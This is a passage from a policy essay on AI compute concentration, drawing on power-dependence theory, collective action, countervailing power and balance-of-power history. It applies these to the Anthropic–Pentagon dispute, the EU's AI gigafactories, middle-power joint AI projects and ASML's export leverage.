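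Two courts reached different conclusions, under different laws, about how much authority the Department had. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that Hegseth's designation broke the law he had relied on. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld, by two votes to one, a designation he had made under a second law. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the first law requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The second covers any person who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation. The Department may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department, which is narrower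 than the ban on all business that Hegseth had announced.

Luxembourg was in a similar position in the old Council of Ministers, where it had no power under one voting rule and a veto under another. Anthropic's resources and conduct were the same in both cases, and the result depended on which law applied. The result is not final, since Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

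The Department also still wanted Anthropic's products. Hegseth had said many other companies could supply the Department, which in Emerson's terms would make it less dependent on any one of them. Yet his officials kept negotiating after the ban, and by August the government was discussing how it might use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Seventeen former national security officials who supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos's cybersecurity abilities as a sign of the harm the ban could do, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If a new Anthropic model can do something that no competitor's can, the Department depends more on Anthropic, even if Anthropic's share of compute stays the same.

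### Size thresholds in law

Lawmakers have an easier task than scholars, because they need only decide which companies must follow a rule. They often do this by choosing a size. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses rely on to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is one if it meets three tests:

- It has had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
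- It provides the same core service, such as a search engine or an app store, in at least three member states.
- For three years the service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

The number of business users comes closer to measuring dependence in Emerson's sense than a count of assets does, because it shows how many companies might suffer if the service changed its terms. But it doesn't show how easily they could leave. The law deals with this by allowing companies to rebut the presumption and by letting the European Commission add services that miss the thresholds. In 2024 the Commission left out Microsoft's Bing search engine, which met the thresholds, and included Apple's iPad operating system, which fell slightly short on monthly users. The Commission thus uses the numbers to decide where to look first, not as the final test.

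California and New York have set thresholds specifically for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold.

One can convert the first number into chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice:

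10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days on one chip

A developer with 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to reach the threshold. Anthropic, which had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in December 2025, would need two and a half days if it used them all. The threshold therefore no longer separates the largest developers from one another, and any company that can rent a large data centre for a few months could cross it.

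SB 53 counts the computing operations that went into a model, regardless of who owned the chips. It therefore covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent chips, but does not cover a cloud company merely because its customer trained a large model. This makes sense because the developer decides how to train and release the model. The law's heaviest duties also depend on revenue, which is a weaker guide. A developer with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell would escape them. A threshold also cannot rank companies. One with revenue of $501 million has the same duties as one with $50 billion, which does not imply that they have the same power.

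### What a share of compute measures

A developer's share of running compute is a fair measure of how much training and serving it can do compared with its competitors. Clancy and Naugle propose a measure for countries that also describes capacity. They modelled it on air power, which analysts assess by how many aircraft of each generation a country can build and fly, so their measure also accounts for whether a country keeps up with each new generation of AI models.

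An owner's share of the world's compute measures how much it could use if it kept all its chips for itself. It could deny others only the compute it rents out. Google owns 25 per cent of the world's compute and its cloud division gets about half of that, so Google could withhold roughly 12 per cent from customers. Meta, which has no cloud business, could withhold none. Microsoft owns less than Google, but it could withhold more if it rents out over three-quarters of its chips.

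Even this corrected share is a maximum, because contracts may forbid an owner to withdraw and customers may have alternatives. The share also does not measure other ways of gaining influence. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all the economic benefit, which could happen without chip ownership changing.

To learn how much power a given share brings, researchers would need outcomes to compare it with, as Beckley, and Carroll and Kenkel, had for wars and disputes. For AI, they would need a record of what each company or government asked of another, what it offered or threatened, and what it got. Most of this information is in private contracts and negotiations. The Department of War's dealings with Anthropic are an exception because they went to court, but cases that reach court, like recorded military disputes, are unlikely to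 be typical.

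## When can weaker actors together offset a dominant one?

People who worry about the power of a few AI companies or countries often advise everyone else to join forces. AI alliances are too few and too recent to show how well that works, but sociologists, economists and historians have studied the same question in markets and wars. Weaker parties also have options other than joining forces.

### Emerson's four moves

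How much each side depends on the other varies with what it wants and what it could get elsewhere, so Emerson reasoned that exactly four changes can make an unequal relation more equal. In the table, A is the stronger side, B is the weaker side, and the last column applies the changes to a start-up that rents all its chips from one cloud company.

| Change | Emerson's term | What the start-up might do |
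|---|---|---|
| B wants less of what A controls | Withdrawal | Drop the product that needs so many chips |
| B finds other sources | Extending the network | Move some of its work to a second cloud |
| A wants more of what B controls | Giving status | Let the cloud company show it off as a prize customer |
| A loses its other sources | Coalition | Bargain jointly with the cloud company's other customers |

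Emerson separated these moves from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party comes to mind the stronger party's demands less. A start-up that decides its supplier's new rules are reasonable feels better about them, but it remains as dependent on the supplier and as exposed to its next demand.

He illustrated the moves with children. Two children who have only each other to play with will probably take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves in and befriends only one of them. The child with two playmates gradually gets its way with both. If the other two become friends, everyone has two playmates and the advantage disappears.

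Two children who seem to have ganged up on a popular third child form a coalition only if that child has to play with both of them or neither. Emerson added that the weaker parties must be able to enjoy together whatever the stronger one provides. Children can easily share a game, but buyers of a scarce batch of chips would first have to agree on how to divide it.

Emerson also reported the direction, but not the size, of results from two experiments. Weak members formed coalitions to control strong ones, but within a coalition, the largest rewards went to the member who depended on it least. He argued that a group's most valued members usually have the best offers elsewhere and are the first to leave, so the group has to give them something extra. This is often prestige, because it is easy to give.

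### Five rivals and a leader

A small model shows why the least dependent member can ask for so much. Suppose a leader holds 25 units of some resource and five rivals hold 10 each. The rivals own twice as much as the leader, but an alliance wastes part of what its members bring. They duplicate work, wait for one another's approval and own equipment that does not fit together. If pooling preserves 60 per cent of the total, the five can use

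5 × 10 × 0.6 = 30

and they beat the leader's 25. If one of them leaves, the other four can use

4 × 10 × 0.6 = 24

and they lose.

Each member can therefore make the alliance fail by leaving. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100, which the five allies would split at 20 each. One member could refuse to sign unless it got 50. The other four might give in, since they would still get 12.5 each instead of nothing. But all five can make the same demand, and together they would be asking for 250, more than the prize is worth.

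The leader can also exploit this by offering one member 21 to stay out, then winning the contest and keeping 79. The alliance could try to keep that member by giving it 60 of the prize, but the others would then have only 10 each, and the leader could buy one of them for 11. However the five divide the prize, at least one gets 20 or less, so the leader can always buy a member for 21.

Recruiting more members helps the alliance, because the leader then has to buy off several of them. In the next table, each member again holds 10 units and would get an equal share of the prize. The leader wins once four or fewer members remain.

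| Members | Units they can use | Members the leader must buy off | Approximate cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 20 |
| 6 | 36 | 2 | 33 |
| 8 | 48 | 4 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| 20 | 120 | 16 | 80 |

Losing less when pooling resources has a similar effect. If pooling preserved 70 per cent of the rivals' resources, any four would have 28 units and could win without the fifth. At 90 per cent, three would be enough. At 50 per cent, even all five could only tie.

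The members could also give up the right to leave by handing their resources to a common board, much as Hobbes's subjects do when they form a commonwealth. Repeated contests also help, because a member that defects this year will face a richer leader and distrustful neighbours next year, so it may ask for far more than 21.

So far we have assumed that the side with more resources always wins. Suppose instead that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources (m = 1 in the contest formula). The alliance then has a 55 per cent chance with all five members (30 / 55) and a 49 per cent chance with four (24 / 49). Removing one member gains the leader about 6 points, which are worth 6 if the prize is 100. That member's share of the alliance's expected winnings is about 11, so it would want more than 11 to leave, and bribing it is no longer worthwhile for the leader. Alliances are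 therefore easiest to break in decisive contests, where pooling resources also changes the result most.

### A thousand people and one campaign

A large alliance is harder to bribe, but its members have less reason to contribute. Once the alliance can win without one of its members, each would prefer to leave the effort to the others. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

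Say 1,000 people would each gain 50 from a campaign that costs each of them 20. If they all pay, each ends up 30 better off. But one person's payment covers only a thousandth of the campaign. If results grow in proportion to spending, that payment raises everyone's gain by 50 / 1,000, or 0.05. The group gains 50 in total from the 20, but the payer gets only 0.05 of it and ends up 19.95 worse off. Each person therefore does better by leaving the campaign to the others, and if everyone reasons this way, there is no campaign.

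Contributing becomes less worthwhile as a group grows, because each member gets a smaller share of the gains. Suppose each 20 spent produces 50 in total, shared equally. In a group of two, the payer gets back 25 and should pay whatever the other person does. In a group of three, the payer gets back 16.67, so paying is no longer worth it. Olson concluded that small groups organise more easily than large ones, although a large group may manage if one member has enough at stake. If one of 1,000 companies would receive half of all the gains from a campaign, it gets back 25 for every 20 it spends, so it will pay for the campaign alone while the other 999 benefit for free.

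Other large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, benefits that go only to people who pay. American farm organisations, for example, offered their members insurance. If the campaign gives each payer a service worth 25 that costs 10 to provide, people will pay 20 for the service alone, leaving 10 from each payment for the campaign.

The 0.05 assumes that every payment helps a little, but a boycott might achieve nothing until 900 people join. One person's decision then matters only if exactly 899 others have joined, so paying 20 for a gain of 50 makes sense only if the chance of that is above 40 per cent. In a crowd the chance is tiny. In the alliance of five it can be close to certain, because the last member to sign can see that the other four already have. The five rivals therefore have little temptation to free ride but a strong temptation to hold out for better terms, while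 the thousand campaigners are more likely to free ride than to hold out.

Taken literally, Olson's argument implies that almost nobody gives money to a campaign that will help everyone, but many people do. They may feel a duty to give or enjoy taking part, which his calculation leaves out. These motives can easily outweigh a loss of 19.95, though perhaps not a loss of 1,995. Large groups are therefore more likely to raise too little than to raise nothing. Their opponent seldom has this difficulty. If the campaign would cost one company 50,000, that company can't rely on others to fight it and will spend what it takes to defend itself.

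### Strong buyers against strong sellers

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith was more hopeful, arguing in *American Capitalism* (1952) that a powerful company gives the people who deal with it a reason to organise, since they can win back part of what it takes from them. He called the result countervailing power. For example, large retail chains might offset the power of a few large manufacturers, or trade unions that of employers. If this happens often enough, a government has less need to break up large companies, because other large organisations already limit their power.

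George Stigler, another economist, replied in 1954 that two strong sides have no particular reason to look after anyone else. They may share the gains between them at the expense of everyone outside the bargain.

A worked example shows that both outcomes are possible. A product has only one manufacturer, which makes it at a cost of 20 a unit. The public buys 100 − P units at a price of P. The shops that sell the product have no costs besides what they pay the manufacturer.

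| Who sells to the public | Manufacturer's price | Shop price | Units sold | Manufacturer's profit | Shops' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small shops | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| One giant retailer | 40 | 70 | 30 | 600 | 900 |
| Several large, competing retailers | 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 0 |

With many small shops, competition keeps the shop price equal to the manufacturer's price, and the manufacturer earns most by charging 60. A giant retailer can bargain that down to 40, but as the only shop, it then earns most by charging customers 70. The retailer makes 900 in profit, the manufacturer's profit falls by 1,000, and the public pays 10 more than before. If the two had agreed on the number of units as well as the price, they would have kept the shop price at 60 and shared a profit of 1,600. The public gains only in the last row, where large retailers win the same discount and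 competition makes them pass it on to customers.

Galbraith's remedy thus benefits the public if the strong buyers compete with one another. In AI, for example, a cloud company that wins a discount from Nvidia will pass it on to the start-ups that rent its chips if they can easily switch to another cloud. Otherwise, it may well keep the discount.

### Who gets a discount on antibiotics

Stigler's objection assumes that large buyers get discounts. Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, tested this assumption with the prices that American drugstores and hospitals paid for 132 antibiotics between 1992 and 1996. They had monthly transaction prices for each drug, dose and manufacturer. They compared chains, defined as companies with at least four drugstores, with smaller independents.

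Antibiotics suit the question because buyers can switch more easily for some drugs than for others. When a customer has a prescription for a patented drug, the drugstore can't substitute a different one. If it refuses to stock the drug, it loses the sale, and the manufacturer knows this. Once the patent expires and several companies sell generic copies, the drugstore can choose the cheapest. Hospitals have more freedom with almost every drug because they can restrict their doctors to an approved list, called a formulary, and leave off any manufacturer that charges too much.

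| Type of antibiotic | Chains compared with independents | Hospitals compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| Brand with no generic rival | 0.2% more | 8% less |
| Brand with generic rivals | 0.3% less | 33% less |
| Generic from one manufacturer | 1.7% less | 15% less |
| Generic from several manufacturers | 0.3% less | 15% less |

(Ellison and Snyder read differences in logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates the big ones. The 33 per cent is really about 28.)

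The chains got almost no discount for their size. For patented drugs, the tiny difference between their prices and the independents' could easily be due to chance, and even the 1.7 per cent difference is only weakly established. Hospitals paid much less than the chains, although they are probably not the larger buyers. When Ellison and Snyder wrote, the biggest drugstore chain, CVS, had over 6,200 stores, while the biggest hospital chain had about 170 hospitals. The data contain no direct measure of each buyer's size, so the comparison between hospitals and chains is less exact than the one between chains and independents.

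The last row of the table fits less well. Drugstores can switch freely between manufacturers of the same generic, yet hospitals paid 15 per cent less. Ellison and Snyder suggest that drugstores avoid switching because regular customers complain when their tablets change colour or shape. Health-maintenance organisations, which control prescriptions as hospitals do but see the same patients for years, got only 4 per cent off these drugs, which supports this explanation. Ellison and Snyder doubt that it accounts for the whole 15 per cent, so hospitals may have some other advantage. Manufacturers also sometimes pay secret rebates, more often to hospitals than to drugstores, so the true hospital discounts may be larger than the table shows.

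Other markets look similar. Britain's Competition Commission found in 2008 that large grocers got discounts on store-brand goods, which many suppliers can make, but little or none on the suppliers' own brands. A study of health insurers in Connecticut found that an insurer's ability to send patients to a cheaper hospital mattered more than its size.

This evidence is discouraging for alliances that only pool their members' orders. Several American states were forming such alliances to buy medicines in the early 2000s, and Ellison and Snyder expected them to save little unless they also adopted a formulary. In Emerson's terms, pooling orders does not by itself reduce the buyers' dependence. If ten universities each have software that runs on only one company's AI model, forming a consortium does not change that, and the company knows they can't switch. One university that can switch to an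 open-weight model within a month may get a better price than the whole consortium. The consortium becomes useful if its members jointly pay to make switching possible.

### Alliances against empires

Many scholars of international relations believe that when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others will combine to stop it. This is the core of balance-of-power theory. Kenneth Waltz, its most influential modern advocate, wrote in 1993 that hegemony (domination by one state) leads to balance, and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

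Europe supplies most of the evidence. Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany in two world wars all met coalitions, and none ended up ruling the continent. But scholars built the theory to explain Europe, so Europe can't show that it holds elsewhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, therefore collected eight case studies of seven other systems of states:

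- Assyria and its neighbours
- Greece and Persia
- the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome
- ancient India
- China before its unification
- Mesoamerica before Columbus
- East Asia from 1300 to 1900

They counted a system as dominated when one state controlled most of it, even if some neighbours stayed free, as the Parthian Empire did next to Rome. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might come to dominate, so a small kingdom that allied with the strongest power to defeat a local enemy was not balancing. They looked at behaviour as well as results because states might have tried hard to stop an empire and lost.

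They found that hegemony was the usual result. The rest of their explanation resembles Olson's argument, applied to war. Stopping an empire benefits every state, including those that send no soldiers, so distant states leave the fighting to the empire's neighbours. The neighbours may decide that submitting on mild terms is safer than resisting alone. Some states help the empire in return for a share of the spoils. Rulers often can't tell which of several ambitious states is the real danger, so an alliance against one may clear the way for another.

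The strongest state can deliberately make all this worse. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, stresses that a would-be conqueror can offer some opponents rewards to stay out, as the leader does in the model of five rivals. It can also bribe officials inside an enemy state. By 221 BCE the state of Qin had conquered all its Chinese rivals.

Individual states can try to catch up by copying the leader's army or tax methods, but such reforms hurt powerful people at home, who resist them. An empire that governs its conquests well, meanwhile, can use the resources it gains from each one to make the next. In the model, the leader's 25 becomes 35 when it takes over a rival, while the other four still have 24 between them.

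Strong local identities help the weaker side because people who hold them rebel more often, which makes them harder to rule. It also helps when new powers appear at the edge of a system, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. Alliances in Europe may have owed much of their success to these newcomers, which a region surrounded by sea or desert would not have had.

Eight cases are too few to show how common balance is, so the book ends with a count that covers most of the known history of state systems. *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), a reader's review of the book, reports that balancing played a role only about half the time. This refutes Waltz's claim about every century, but it also means that domination was far from inevitable.

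Alliances did not necessarily stop half of all would-be empires. A region can have several strong states because none was ever able to conquer the others, even if no state balanced against another. States can also balance energetically and be conquered anyway. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, asked scholars to use separate theories to explain why power ends up evenly spread and how states respond to threats. He reviewed four recent books on the subject and concluded that together they give strong evidence against treating an even spread of power as the normal condition of world politics.

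### When the leader is too far ahead

A leader's size affects its rivals in two ways, since a larger leader is more frightening and also harder to beat. In the model, with each rival holding 10 units and pooling preserving 60 per cent, the number of partners needed rises with the leader's holding:

| Leader holds | Rivals needed to beat it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 |
| 30 or more | All five are not enough |

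The rivals have more reason to combine as the leader's strength rises to 25. At 30 or above, they have none, because even an alliance of all of them cannot win and their effort would be wasted. We would therefore expect few alliances against a weak leader, more against a strong one, and few again against a very strong one.

Levy and Thompson (2007) report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that the great powers regularly balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker.

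In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson examined coalitions over the last five centuries and found balancing against the leading sea power much less common than balancing on land. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, while alliances on the leader's side became more frequent and larger.

Levy and Thompson's explanation is that other great powers have less to fear from a sea power, which mostly wants access to markets, than from a land power, which usually grows by taking its neighbours' territory. A large lead may also deter opponents, as in the model, and a rich leader has more to offer its friends. All three explanations predict fewer coalitions against a stronger sea power, so the number of coalitions can't show which one is right.

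In a 2008 book, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth applied the argument about deterrence to the United States after the Cold War. They argued that its lead was too great for other states to realistically balance against it. Other governments disliked American dominance. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that France's whole foreign policy aimed at a world with several poles. But France remained an American ally, and no group of great powers formed a military alliance against the United States.

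Some scholars argued that governments were resisting in milder ways, which they called soft balancing. Others replied that this was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. The objection is fair, because if every disagreement with the leader counts as balancing, nothing could show that balancing is absent.

The rise of China has reopened the dispute. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks (2023) still argued that the world has neither two leading powers nor several. A reply published by the Cato Institute accepts that the United States can balance any single country more easily than that country can balance it. But it argues that whether countries balance matters more than how intensely they do so, and that Washington's worries, despite a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion, show that other countries are balancing against it.

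This shows less than the reply claims. Rivals may build up their forces because they expect to match the leader, or only to make it riskier for the leader to coerce them, and Washington would worry in both cases. Forecasts in this field also have a poor record. In *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal's symposium on the 2008 book, Brendan Simms recalled that people had predicted American decline twenty years earlier because of a budget deficit, but two more decades of American hegemony followed.

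The leaders in AI are so far more like sea powers than like Napoleon, because they mostly sell access to what they have. Levy and Thompson's evidence suggests that a longer lead would tend to bring them more partners and fewer opponents. The comparison is loose, since Britain's trading partners in the nineteenth century did not run their offices and armies on machinery that Britain could switch off. Customers of the leading AI companies increasingly do something like this, and if a company or its government cut off access, its partners would have a stronger reason to work together.

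## Could other countries pool enough to offset the United States and China?

Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 18 per cent in countries other than the United States and China. If all those other countries pooled their chips, they would have a quarter as much compute as the United States. Under the contest formula, their chance of winning against it would be 20 per cent when m is 1 and 6 per cent when m is 2. If poor coordination also wasted two-fifths of the pooled compute, as in the model of five rivals and a leader, their chance when m is 1 would fall to 13 per cent.

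The governments could not use the whole 18 per cent anyway, because some of these chips are in data centres that American companies own and many are in use by customers.

However, the union would not need to match a whole country to train a leading model, because no American lab uses all the chips in the United States. Eighteen per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 3.6 million, about twice what OpenAI was using then. If governments could divert a fifth of that to a joint project, the project would have 720,000, more than SpaceXAI but fewer than the other four frontier labs. After losing two-fifths of those to poor coordination, it would have about 430,000, fewer than any of the five.

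A narrower count, which covers only large AI clusters that researchers have identified, gives a much lower figure. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the G7 countries without the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, against 1,079,000 for the United States. Both numbers are too low because some clusters are left out, but they suggest that few of the union's chips are in clusters big enough to train a leading model.

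### Europe's seven gigafactories

The European Union has the most advanced plan for increasing its share. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. The EU and national governments would provide about €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*).

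The total of €30 billion, or about $35 billion, is small next to American companies' spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, more than 20 times as much, according to plans Fortune reported in October. Some of the American money will go to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the European money has to last several years.

Most of Europe's money is also uncertain. The EU has €1 billion of its promised €5 billion available now, and the rest depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that its members have not agreed on, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Public funds would pay only for chips, and the companies would have to pay for buildings, staff and electricity.

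The sites would still be large by European standards. Observator News' *UE a lansat un program de 30 mld. € pentru 7 gigafabrici* describes four smaller sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three larger ones with up to 100,000 each, for a total of at most 600,000. If each chip does the work of five H100s, the seven sites would have up to 3 million H100-equivalents. The world had about 31 million in mid-2026, and Epoch AI finds that chip sales, measured by computing power, are growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, it would exceed 190 million by mid-2028, when the first sites should open, and all seven together would hold less than 2 per cent of it.

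Governments and companies are keen to host the EU's AI gigafactories. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge, said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) that the Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 locations. Agreeing on who pays has been harder. EuroHPC, the EU body that runs the tender, has twice postponed the deadline for the larger sites, first from 12 November to 3 December because governments wanted more time to arrange finance and contracts. The deadline is now 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

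Every bid needs a national government's backing, so countries are mostly competing for sites. One exception is a consortium led by Nokia and the telecoms company Telia that would connect data centres in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (TelecomTV, *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*).

Potential bidders also doubt that there is enough demand, because few European companies want to train their own models. The tender requires an even split between training and use, while the experts Fakti quotes put current demand at about 30 per cent training and 70 per cent use. EuroHPC and 18 governments will pool money to buy some of the capacity, but they will share it among universities, start-ups and public bodies. The gigafactories would therefore serve Europe more as another cloud supplier than as a competitor to OpenAI. That would still be useful in Emerson's terms, since it would give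 customers an alternative. The chips will probably be American, though, as the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply them.

### Proposals for a joint AI project

Some researchers want middle powers, or mid-sized countries with some influence, to build a frontier model together. Their economic argument is that countries can save money by sharing the cost of training, which is the same whether a million people use the model or a billion. Sharing the cost of serving the model saves little, because that cost grows with each user. Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries could split that cost at about $2 billion each.

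They also expect such a project to attract talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of these researchers left for American labs years ago and would need a good reason to return.

Leicht (2026), who is usually sceptical of such projects, calculated in *The Moonshot* that a coalition would need much more, about $500 billion over four years, to reach the frontier and stay there. Some $275–300 billion would buy and house 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. Staff would cost $65 billion, because the project would have to match American pay without offering shares that might soar in value. Another $80 billion would go on maintaining voters' support, for example through electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres.

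The two estimates differ so much because Abecassis and colleagues priced a single cluster, while Leicht included the computing a lab needs for experiments and for the AI agents that write its code. Current prices support Leicht's estimate. According to his essay, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent one data centre. The *Blueprint* projected that the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion to build.

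Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea leave general-purpose models to others and concentrate on AI for robots, hospitals, power grids and railways. In these areas buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. The project would start from Noetra, a Japanese effort to build models for robots, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested. Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* proposes a similar project that would start smaller, with a 36-month programme in which a few countries would jointly own computing capacity, data and models.

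| Plan | Members | Likely cost | Money so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership to train a frontier model (*Blueprint*) | Mid-sized economies with AI expertise | Tens of billions of dollars | None known |
| Frontier lab owned mainly by governments (*The Moonshot*) | EU, Canada and Australia at first | About $500 billion | None known |
| Industrial AI coalition (*Middle power AI agency*) | Europe, Japan and South Korea | Several hundred billion dollars | None known beyond Noetra's own investors |
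| EU gigafactories | EU countries | €30 billion | €1 billion of EU money |

The plan with the most public money is also the least ambitious. Companies, including Cohere in Canada and Aleph Alpha in Germany, have begun to combine across borders without waiting for governments (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*).

Leicht expects the United States to try to buy off members one at a time, as the leader does in the model of five rivals. For example, it could offer Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably stay in, because they need American security guarantees. He proposes that members commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, on terms that stop them taking it back.

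The United States may also object to the alliance itself. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. In August, Reuters reported a draft State Department letter saying that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter seems to be aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a joint European and Asian AI lab. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

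Supporters of pooling often cite Airbus, which European governments built up from the 1970s into a rival to the American aircraft makers. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced standards but no competitor to the American clouds. Airbus had a budget, a company responsible for delivery, and binding orders from airlines. For AI, governments could provide the orders. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so promising 1 per cent of that to joint suppliers would give them €20 billion a year, twice the public money for the gigafactories. However, hospitals and ministries might have to use worse products in the meantime.

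Leicht thinks a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier is pointless, because a second-best model won't protect countries if Washington restricts access to the best ones, and they can buy American models if it doesn't. This leaves out the possibility that access is interrupted temporarily or becomes much more expensive. A model a few months behind could then keep most offices running and would give a government an alternative to cite when negotiating prices.

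### National models and guaranteed access

A country that builds its own models avoids having to agree with partners, and can adapt them to its language and laws. South Korea has done well at this, producing eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to government figures that Brookings cites. But every country that trains its own model pays the fixed costs again. El Periódico's *Estados Unidos y China lideran la carrera por la IA* reported that, by one index, only one of the 20 strongest language models in mid-2026 was European, from the French company Mistral. National models also run largely on foreign hardware. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so US export rules would apply to it.

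Governments can instead align with a superpower in return for better access. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives the United Arab Emirates as its main example. The UAE offered the United States money, energy and a site for data centres, and in return got the use of advanced chips and models without having to develop either. This is Emerson's third move, in which the weaker side makes itself more valuable to the stronger one. Most middle powers have less spare money and energy to offer. For them, alignment would be faster and cheaper than any coalition, as long as the access lasted.

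On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

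A contract with Anthropic would not have helped a foreign customer, because the order came from the government. A treaty with Washington might offer more protection, but Leicht notes that officials were dealing with a domestic security problem and hardly considered allies. Chatham House recommends that aligned countries keep enough expertise to leave, and it describes Japan as hedging by buying American chips and models while funding its own. Hedging costs more than relying on one supplier, and each supplier's government may suspect the country of favouring the other.

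### Withholding machines, chips and memory

Middle powers control several things that American AI companies need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan has the chip manufacturer TSMC, and South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. These chokepoints could give small countries influence far beyond their share of compute.

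The Dutch government has used ASML's position mainly against China, at American request. In 2019 US officials persuaded the Dutch prime minister not to renew a licence for EUV sales to China, before ASML had shipped any EUV machines there, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. During the dispute over Greenland, analysts at the Dutch think tank DenkWerk suggested limiting ASML's exports to the United States as well, according to NL Times' *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*.

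The Netherlands would find it hard to use ASML's chipmaking machines as leverage against the United States. According to Tech Policy Press, export control is a national power under EU law, so Washington can pressure the Netherlands alone, and the Netherlands could less easily replace American markets and components than the United States could do without Dutch consent. The US Foreign Direct Product Rule also lets Washington restrict goods made abroad with American technology, including some of ASML's machines. Even an effective ban on new machines would work slowly, because TSMC could keep making Nvidia's chips with the machines it already has. Refusing to service those machines would work faster, but it would hurt Taiwan first.

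The Dutch are resisting the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026), and Dutch members of parliament have since written to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). If the bill fails, ASML's importance may be part of the reason, though American companies with sales in China also have reasons to oppose it.

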